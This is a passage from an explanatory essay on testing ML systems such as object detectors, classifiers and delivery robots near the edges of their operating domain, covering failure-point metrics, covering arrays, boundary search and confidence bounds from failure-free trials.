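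Missed alarms distinguish the table from the network. A check for ties or for a visit count of zero catches every empty row, so the table can switch to a fallback before it acts. The network has no rows to count, and requiring a minimum lead for its top choice can't separate its mistake from its correct choices. Time to fallback also distinguishes them, since a fallback that depends on such an alarm starts at once for the table and never for the network. The objective test distinguishes an empty row from a learned substitute goal, as in CoinRun, but the network's mistake doesn't involve a different goal.

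The gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy can separate a confident mistake from an uncertain one. Suppose two networks sort unfamiliar images into ten classes, and both are right 10 per cent of the time, so their success curves are identical at that severity. One has drifted to giving the same answer every time and reports 10 per cent confidence, so its gap is zero. The other reports 99 per cent confidence, so its gap is 89 points.

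### The average first failure coefficient

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, propose a measure based on the point of first failure. It applies to object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image and label them. The researchers start with a clear image and add artificial weather, a little more each time, until the detector's output changes. The first failure coefficient of image x is

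FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) ≠ M(x) },

where φ(x, i) is the image with weather of strength i added, on a scale from 0 to 1, and M is the detector. Two outputs count as the same if the labels match and the boxes overlap by more than a set amount. The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the mean over all images, so a higher percentage means that the detector's output stays the same for longer.

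Pettersen and Zhu used 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They added fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness in steps of 2.5 per cent. Faster R-CNN's score averaged 71.9 per cent over the seven conditions, compared with 43.5 for YOLOv11s, 43.0 for YOLOv5s and 39.6 for Detectron2.

The two YOLO scores are averages of very different numbers.

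| Condition | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Brightness | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Darkness | 88.5% | 90.5% |

YOLOv11s, the newer version, leads by half a point overall, but YOLOv5s leads by 39.2 to 38.8 per cent if only fog, rain and snow count. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the quality of a robustness estimate depends heavily on which kinds of damage the test includes. It also warns that kinds of damage can overlap, meaning that models that do well on one also tend to do well on another. A test with several overlapping kinds in effect counts the same ability more than once.

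Separate scores for each condition are more useful than an average, which can hide a decline in one of them. In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu tested detectors that find cones for an autonomous racing team. After extra training that included artificial weather, one model's average rose from 83.9 to 89.6 per cent, and its score for sun flare rose from 65 to 92.5. In snow, however, the original model scored 72.4 per cent, and none of the retrained models scored above 69.7.

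The method doesn't need labeled images because it compares each output with the detector's output on the clear image. It also searches for the point of failure instead of testing a few preset levels.

### When a changed output isn't a failure

The AFFC can count an improvement as a failure, as when a detector calls a lorry a car in clear weather but labels it correctly in fog. A broken detector that always outputs the same box and label would score 100 per cent. The experiment also used only the best-recognised object in each image, so a detector that kept detecting the car ahead but stopped detecting a pedestrian wouldn't have failed. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that this simplification may have caused errors.

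Shen and colleagues measured how often a model's outputs were correct and how often they stayed the same, and the two measures can rank models differently. When they added noise to images, one classifier gave more correct answers than another but changed more of the answers it had given on the clean images. Measuring how often outputs stay the same is still useful after deployment, when nobody knows the right answers.

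Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, define a failure point as the lowest severity at which a classifier misclassifies an image. This avoids rewarding a classifier for giving the same wrong answer at every severity, but it requires labelled images in which the object remains recognisable as severity increases. They therefore used automatic filters to remove images that no longer showed the right class.

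### What the mean leaves out

If an output never changes back once it has changed, the AFFC is the area under a curve that shows the share of images whose output is still unchanged at each strength. It is therefore another average, and systems A, B and C would tie on it if "success" meant an unchanged output. All of A's images keep their original output for three of the five levels. B's images are split evenly between lasting one, two, three, four and five levels, which also averages three, and C's average is three as well.

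A safe limit should come from the earliest failures rather than the mean. Pettersen and Zhu treat Faster R-CNN's mean fog score of 70 per cent as a limit above which the detector is likely to fail. If the failure points followed a bell curve around 70, half of the images would fail in lighter fog. With a standard deviation of 25 points, about what the researchers found for Detectron2 in fog, one image in twenty would fail before the fog reached 29 per cent. Two of the 28 combinations of detector and condition had standard deviations above 30 points, and Pettersen and Zhu suggest that any limit may need to include the spread.

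The step size also affects the score. The search records the first tested strength at which the output changes, so the true failure point can be up to 2.5 points lower. If failure points are spread evenly between steps, the average error is 1.25 points. That error is more than twice the gap between the two YOLO versions, but it should affect both about equally.

Smaller steps reduce that error but give the detector more chances to fail by accident. If every tested strength had an independent 1 per cent chance of changing the output, the output would change at least once in 33 per cent of images with 40 steps, and in 63 per cent with 100 steps. A binary search, which keeps halving the range, would need far fewer tests. But it is reliable only if outputs never change back, and Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether that is true of object detectors.

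### Artificial weather and real weather

A fog strength of 70 per cent is a software setting, not a visibility in metres. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that these settings must be matched to real measurements before they can serve as operating limits. The effect of some settings also increases unevenly. All four detectors became much less confident between 0 and 2.5 per cent snow, then gradually regained confidence as the snow got heavier. In rain, their confidence dropped abruptly at about 40 and 60 per cent. The researchers blame the software, because every detector reacted at the same points. This flaw may partly explain the YOLO models' low snow scores.

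*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared how models performed on artificially damaged images and in real bad weather. The models label every pixel of a street scene, and all were trained on the same set of street images. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance on the artificial images perfectly predicted differences between models in real conditions, and 0 would mean no linear relationship between the two.

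| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds of damage | All bad conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificially damaged images are reliable for comparing models overall, though not for every condition. For example, artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. A high correlation between artificial and real scores also doesn't show where failure begins. If every model scored 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, the correlation would be perfect, but a limit based on the artificial images would overstate how much snow the models can handle.

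More realistic image generators have a different weakness. They can change the scene as well as the weather, and if one removes a parked car, a detector that doesn't find the car is correct. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) sorts failed images by what went wrong. The scene's content had changed in 28 per cent of 834 failed snow images and 10 per cent of 426 failed fog images.

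Real images avoid these problems but are scarce. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), the Foggy Driving test set has only 101 images. The project behind that paper investigates whether setting a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather can help a detector find objects it would otherwise miss. The goal is to limit the expected share of missed objects and report the resulting false detections, so that an improvement in one can't hide a worsening of the other.

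### Benchmarks with fixed severity levels

The older alternative to searching for a failure point is to test every model at the same few levels. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by damaging the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. It has 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and file compression, each at five levels. For each kind c, a classifier's score is

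CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) ÷ Σ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where E(s, c) is its error rate at severity s, the sums run over the five levels, and AlexNet is an older network that serves as a baseline. The final score, called mCE, is the average over all 15 kinds, and lower is better.

A classifier can score well on corrupted images simply because it makes few errors on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative measure, which subtracts the clean error rate, to show which classifiers degrade "more gracefully". By this measure, robustness seemed to have declined from AlexNet to ResNet, a later and more accurate design.

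Neither version can distinguish a sudden failure from a gradual decline, because both add up the errors over all five levels. Systems A, B and C each have error rates that add up to 200. Suppose A and B succeed in every normal trial and C in 80 per cent. The relative version subtracts 20 points at each level for C, which leaves 100, but A and B still tie at 200. "Gracefully" here describes the total loss of performance, however suddenly it happens.

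ImageNet-C remains in use, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes it as a benchmark for methods that adjust a model during use. But its level numbers aren't a common scale. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, applied ImageNet-C's methods and others to 5,000 COCO images to test object detectors. They measured how much each level changed the images, using several measures of image quality. On one that estimates visible difference, where higher means more damage, some of the scores were:

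| Kind of damage | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| Pixelation | 0.108 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.295 | 0.340 |
| Spatter | 0.030 | 0.178 | 0.264 | 0.312 | 0.394 |
| Colour saturation | 0.112 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.256 | 0.337 |

The mildest noise changes an image more than pixelation at level 4, and colour saturation does less damage at level 3 than at level 1. Spatter increases more between levels 1 and 2 than in any later step, so a detector's performance could seem to drop sharply there only because the levels are unevenly spaced. Becker and colleagues therefore publish the measured damage beside each level. They warn that these measures don't show how hard an image is for a detector, so a tester still needs the success curve.

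Fixed levels can also miss part of the range. Shen and colleagues divided the range from an undamaged image to one with no visible information into 40 equal parts. For the nine kinds of damage they checked, ImageNet-C covered between 33 and 59 per cent of them. It had almost no images with mild Gaussian noise. One classifier beat another on ImageNet-C's noisy images but lost to it when Shen and colleagues tested the full range.

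The highest level of damage can be too severe to be informative. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out ImageNet-C's level 5 because the damage often hides the object. If nobody could identify the object, a score of zero doesn't count against the classifier, though a confident answer still does. Testing people on the same task helps show where it becomes impossible. Shen and colleagues collected answers from 7,718 people and found that human accuracy fell slowly at first, then more quickly after a turning point that varied with the kind of damage.

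A high score may also mean that the test conditions are no longer unfamiliar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large collections of web images already contain blur, noise and compression, so a model trained on them has seen much of what ImageNet-C tests. They created six stranger distortions, such as mosaics of smaller pictures and grids of light and dark squares. Each has five levels, adjusted so that accuracy falls from almost perfect to no better than guessing. Scores for nine web-trained models had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with 10 on older test sets. The best models matched or beat the best of the 19 people tested. These images are good for testing unfamiliar inputs, but distortions like the mosaics don't occur on the road, so the results can't be used to set an operating limit for driving.

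CNS-Bench is more realistic. It uses an image generator that can increase snow, fog or a painting style continuously. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 such changes and found real examples of the difference between systems A and B. As images became more like paintings, failures of the network ConvNeXt rose sharply at one severity, while DeiT3's increased gradually. The ranking of models also changed with severity. Many classifiers failed abruptly on cartoons, possibly because they chose "comic book", an ImageNet class that reasonably describes the picture but counts as an error.

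Scores for separate images can't show how long a system takes to raise an alarm or recover. *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (2024) tests how well classifiers adapt using CCC, a test set in which one kind of image damage gradually changes into another at three different speeds. To measure fallback and recovery, a tester would also have to return to normal images and record when the system stops and resumes relying on its learned answer.

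## How should test cases near the edge be chosen?

Testers need two separate sets of cases near the edge of a system's design domain. They build one set to find failures, by combining conditions and searching for the point where the system starts to fail. They draw the other at random to estimate how often failures happen.

### How combinations multiply

Suppose a delivery robot's domain has six attributes: rainfall, light, temperature, slope, crowding and speed. The domain has an edge wherever one attribute reaches a limit, and a corner where several do at once, such as heavy rain at dusk on a steep street. If every attribute has a lower and an upper limit, there are 12 edges and 2⁶ = 64 corners where all six are at a limit. The robot may cope with each limit separately and still fail at a corner. If one attribute's limit depends on another attribute, as with ISO's lower maximum speed in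 rain, some of these corners fall outside the domain.

With five levels for each attribute, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At one minute per trial, a simulator would take 11 days to run each combination once and almost nine years to run each 300 times.

Covering every pair of levels takes only 25 tests. There are 15 pairs of attributes, each with 25 pairs of levels, which makes 375 pairs to cover. One test contains 15 of them, so no list shorter than 25 can be enough. To build a list of exactly 25, number the levels from 0 to 4, let a and b run through all 25 pairs of numbers, and set the six attributes to

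a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. For a = 1 and b = 3, the levels are 1, 3, 4, 2, 0 and 3. Any two of the six values determine a and b, so each pair of levels appears in exactly one test.

Mathematicians call such a list a covering array. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) gives a general rule for when the number of levels, q, is prime: q² tests cover all pairs for up to q + 1 attributes, and qᵗ tests cover all groups of t. The robot needs 125 tests to cover every triple and 625 to cover every group of four. NCSS's software manual *Taguchi Designs* lists the same 25-test design for six attributes with five levels each.

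For most other sizes, nobody knows the shortest possible list. In *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, Hiess and Kampel (2025) studied 20 yes-or-no attributes, which have more than a million combinations. Researchers had known for decades that 18 tests cover every triple, but proving that 17 are not enough took almost 512 days of computing.

The 25 tests contain only a fifth of the robot's possible triples, so a failure that needs three particular levels has a one-in-five chance of showing up. If it needs four, the chance is one in 25. How much this matters depends on how many conditions a typical failure needs. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that nearly all involve six or fewer. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports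 that in one web server, a single value triggered about 40 per cent of failures, and combinations of up to three values accounted for almost 90 per cent.

These figures come from ordinary software, where a fault often sits in a branch of code that runs only under certain conditions. A network mixes all its inputs, so its failures may depend on more of them. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes covering arrays as a supplement to methods such as random sampling, because a fault may need more conditions than the array covers. Still, *ComOpT* (2021) used covering arrays to test Baidu's Apollo driving system in a simulator and found cases where it hit crossing pedestrians or couldn't make a simple right turn.

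Some combinations can't occur, such as snow at 30°C. Deleting a test because it contains one impossible pair also removes up to 14 possible pairs. The tester has to state the impossible combinations first and then build a list of tests that excludes them, as ComOpT does.

### What boundary coverage leaves out

Programmers have long tested values just on either side of a limit. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026) traces this practice to the software-testing author Myers and the principle that defects are densest at boundaries. If a programmer types "more than 40" instead of "40 or more", only an input of exactly 40 will reveal the mistake.

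Boundary coverage applies the idea to a design domain. *ODD boundary coverage* (Learnout, 2026), an abstract for a company's conference talk, describes it as a measure of whether tests exercise the domain's limits, regardless of how many tests there are. A simple version is the share of limits that have at least one test just inside and one just outside. If the robot has such tests for 9 of its 12 limits, boundary coverage is 75 per cent.

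A learned policy has no explicit code for its domain's limits, so there is no particular reason to expect its failures to cluster there. The military-base vehicle has a limit of 25 mph but was trained at up to 35 mph, and its driving could fail at 25, 35, 50 or any other speed. The small heating network's training data ended at e = 3, and its choice was wrong from about e = 4.43. Tests therefore need to cover both sides of the written limit and of the end of the training data, then search for the point where behaviour changes.

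Full coverage of each limit also says little about combinations. Five tests are enough to visit all five levels of all six attributes, but they contain at most 75 of the 375 pairs, or 20 per cent. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated driving tests is adequate, combines both kinds of coverage:

Cov = α · Σ w_d · Cov_d + (1 − α) · Cov_pair.

Cov_d is the share of categories in dimension d that the tests reached, w_d is that dimension's weight, and Cov_pair is the share of pairs they reached. With α = 0.5, the five tests would score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 per cent. It is more useful to report category and pair coverage separately, because the combined score hides how few pairs the tests contain.

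Boundary tests also miss gaps inside the domain. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) addresses this by listing combinations that could occur but never appeared in recorded drives. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes matching every permitted scenario to the data points that show it, so a scenario with no data points is a gap. The base vehicle's early summer mornings would appear in such a list if someone had made time of day an attribute. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that a domain's specification may not capture every possible scenario, and no coverage figure includes scenarios that the specification omits. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that calls deciding how much coverage is enough an open challenge, because combinatorial methods have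 no systematic way to determine it.

### Searching for the point of failure

The simplest method is to raise the severity one level at a time until the system fails. It is faster to start with a level where the system succeeds and a higher one where it fails, test the level midway between them, and repeat with the half that has a success at one end and a failure at the other. This takes about ten tests on a scale of 1,000 levels.

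Halving assumes that once the system fails at some severity, it fails at every higher one. Suppose the rain sensor makes the robot slow to half speed at level 7 and above.

| Rainfall level | 0–4 | 5–6 | 7–11 | 12–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | full | full | half | half |
| Result | success | failure | success | failure |

The tester starts from levels 0 and 16, then tries 8 (success), 12 (failure), 10 (success) and 11 (success), and concludes that the robot is safe up to level 11. The robot does go from success to failure between levels 11 and 12, because halving always ends with a success next to a failure. But it also fails at level 5, and rain at that level is much more common. Testing one level at a time from level 1 would have found this failure on the fifth trial.

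A tester can combine the two methods by sweeping the whole range in coarse steps, then halving every interval whose endpoints give different results. A sweep of every fourth level (0, 4, 8, 12, 16) misses the failures at 5 and 6, while a sweep of every second level catches the one at 6. A sweep can miss any band of failures narrower than its step, so testers should report the step size with their results.

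A halving search can also go wrong by chance. Suppose the agreed limit is a 90 per cent success rate and the robot succeeds in only 60 per cent of trials at level 8. A single trial at that level has a 60 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes, the tester will not test below level 8 again. The tester needs repeated trials at each level before choosing which half to search next.

### Pairs of cases on either side of a failure

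When inputs vary in several attributes, the points where a system starts to fail form a surface, and repeatedly halving an interval along one line finds only one point on it. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that looks for many such points by producing pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles and one that it doesn't.

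DeepJanus starts with an input the system handles and makes a slightly changed copy. It then runs the system on both and scores each result. For a car that must stay in its lane, the score is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre, so it turns negative when the car leaves the lane. The program multiplies the two scores and gives priority to pairs with a low product. A pair that scores 0.5 and 0.2 has a product of 0.1. If further changes turn the second score into −0.1, the product is negative, which means the system handles one input and fails on the other. The program also gives priority to pairs whose two inputs are similar and that differ from the pairs it has already stored, so that it doesn't keep finding the same weakness.

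Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of a lane-keeping network in a driving simulator. The poor one had trained on a single wavy road, and the good one on a set that included 30 other types of road. To decide whether a failure mattered, they checked each road against US highway guidelines, which require a curve radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 mph. DeepJanus found 142 failing roads for the good network, of which only 1 met the guidelines, and 229 for the poor one, of which 56 did.

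A second test used handwritten digits. People could read 69 of 90 images misclassified by a classifier that was 99 per cent accurate on standard test images, and 82 of 90 misclassified by one that was 84 per cent accurate. Even the more accurate classifier failed on many readable digits, which you would not expect from its score on the standard images.

Riccio and Tonella also measured how far the failing inputs were from a simple reference, such as a straight road. They report that this distance separates good systems from poor ones, but for the failing roads the difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.09). The search changed only the shape of the road, always on a clear day, so the results don't cover other weather or lighting. The search also needs a realistic model of the inputs, because otherwise it finds failures on roads nobody would build.

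*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) uses an image generator to look for inputs on which a classifier's top classes have nearly equal confidence. In the small heating network, a similar search for ties would find the crossing at e = 4.43, and a simulator could then show that the controller makes the wrong choice beyond it. Many ties are harmless, however, because even a good policy has to switch actions somewhere.

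*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) maps whole regions of failure. In a simulated scenario with three parameters, another vehicle cut in front of the car under test, and all the dangerous cases found formed one region. The paper compares the two cases farthest apart, attributes both to the car's delayed response, and concludes that cases in one region share a cause. Two cases are weak evidence for that conclusion, but if it holds, testers could investigate one case per region.

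Search works best on attributes that vary smoothly, such as speed or distance. Attributes such as road type or vehicle colour have no intermediate values to try. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) therefore uses a covering array to choose the categories and a search to adjust the continuous values.

### Controls that make a failure interpretable

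A simulator can separate rain's effect on the camera image from its effect on the road, because it can change the road's grip without changing the image. The tester runs the same trips, with the same traffic and starting positions, in four versions. These invented figures give the percentage of trips completed.

| | Normal grip | Wet grip |
|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 95 | 88 |
| Blurred image | 90 | 45 |

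Blur alone lowers the completion rate by 5 percentage points, and wet grip alone lowers it by 7. If the effects added up, the car would complete 83 per cent of trips with both, but it completes 45. Most of the loss comes from the combination, perhaps because the car detects obstacles later and also needs longer to stop. Changing one variable at a time identifies the separate effects, but the fourth version, which has both changes, is needed to measure their combined effect.

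The tester should also run the altered simulator with the change set to zero. If performance still drops, the editing software is causing the drop.

An agent may also fail a test because no system could succeed in the new condition. Training a comparison agent in that condition, as Witty and colleagues did for Amidar, can show that success is possible. If the comparison agent also fails, the condition may be impossible, or the agent may have needed more training. Changes that make the task easier, like those Blüml and colleagues made to Atari games, avoid much of this problem.

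Test cases in gaps inside the domain need a separate score from cases outside it, because the designer has promised that the system will work inside the domain. The base vehicle's operator is entitled to run it at seven on a summer morning but not at midnight, so only a failure at seven would break that promise.

For a Q-table, the tester should report results for visited and unvisited states separately. Suppose 90 trials of the heating controller start in visited states and all succeed. Another five start in rooms hotter than any in training and fail, and five start in rooms colder than any in training and succeed. The overall success rate is 95 per cent, but it is 100 per cent for visited states and 50 per cent for unvisited ones. The tester can then reverse the order of the actions in the program's list and repeat the test. Only the results in unvisited states change, which confirms that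 the tie-break decided them.

A network, unlike a Q-table, has no empty rows, so the tester has to vary the direction of a change as well as its size. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, blur and stray pixels affected the age estimates differently, so testing only one of them would have been misleading. If each of the robot's six attributes can go up, go down or stay the same, there are 3⁶ − 1 = 728 directions. A tester can practically start with the 12 that change one attribute and the 60 that change two, trying several sizes of change in each direction.

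### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials and no failures, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. One failure in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the tester would need 473 trials with only one failure to bring it back below 1 per cent.

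The bound applies only to the conditions of the trials. If the tester ran all 300 at rainfall level 3, the bound does not cover level 4. To get the same bound at each of five levels, the tester needs 300 clean trials per level, or 1,500 in total. To be 95 per cent confident that all five bounds hold together, the tester needs about 459 per level, because each bound has its own chance of being wrong.

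Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* with a car that drives one mile through central Manhattan at 6 p.m. without a crash. The same kind of calculation gives an upper bound of 0.9 deaths per mile, with 90 per cent confidence. The bound would be the same for a mile on empty streets at 3 a.m., because the formula includes only the number of miles.

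The trials must also be independent. If a simulator has no randomness, repeating a run 300 times gives the same result each time. The rule for when to stop testing matters too. A system that fails in 1 per cent of trials has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row, but if the tester makes 20 such attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent.

Cases chosen by search can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The poor network failed on all 229 of DeepJanus's roads, and 56 of those roads were valid, so 24 per cent is the share of failures that occurred on valid roads, not the share of roads on which the network fails. But a single valid failure disproves a claim that the system handles every condition in its domain.

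Covering arrays have a similar limitation, because they give rare and common combinations equal weight. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86 per cent. For the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Both testers could have calculated this figure by weighting their separate accuracies for cats and dogs by that ratio.

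Wiesbrock therefore proposes adding probabilities to the description of a domain. Engineers state how common each condition is and how conditions depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, and the tester samples cases according to those probabilities. The accuracy of the resulting failure rate depends on the accuracy of those probabilities, which are hardest to estimate near the edge, where conditions are rare. Weng and colleagues raise the same concern about importance sampling, a method that tests rare cases more often and then weights the results to correct for this.

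### Simulators, tracks and published tests

O'Malley (2023) explains in *A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology* that dangerous situations are too rare on open roads for testing, and that equipment and safety rules make complex ones hard to stage on a track. Testers can stage almost anything in a simulator, but they still can't be sure they have included enough of the rare situations that matter.

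A simulator's errors matter most in cases close to the point of failure. Suppose a car brakes from 20 metres a second for an obstacle 42 metres away. With a simulated friction coefficient of 0.5, it stops in about 41 metres. If the real road has a coefficient of 0.45, it needs about 45 metres and hits the obstacle. The same error would make no difference if the obstacle were 80 metres away. Testers should therefore repeat some cases from both sides of the simulated boundary on a track and measure how far the real boundary is from the simulated one.

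Developers can tune a system to a published test set, and O'Malley warns that high scores would then give false confidence. But if every case is random, nobody can compare two vehicles fairly. He proposes using both a standard set, based on 37 pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA, and a partly random set that the developer can't anticipate. He has not yet tried the method on a physical vehicle.

If a system scores 98 per cent on the standard set and 85 on the random one, its developer may have tuned it to the standard set, or the random cases may be harder. Testing a second system whose developer never saw the standard set can help show which explanation is right. If its score also drops by 13 points, the random cases are probably harder.

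Covering arrays can be made unpredictable too. Hiess and Kampel note that swapping the labels of an attribute's levels doesn't affect an array's coverage. For the robot, there are about three trillion ways to relabel the levels, and the 25 tests still cover all 375 pairs under each one. The tester can therefore pick a new labelling at random for every round. Each round needs new cases because, once a developer has seen the old ones and retrained the system on them, those cases no longer test how it handles unfamiliar conditions.
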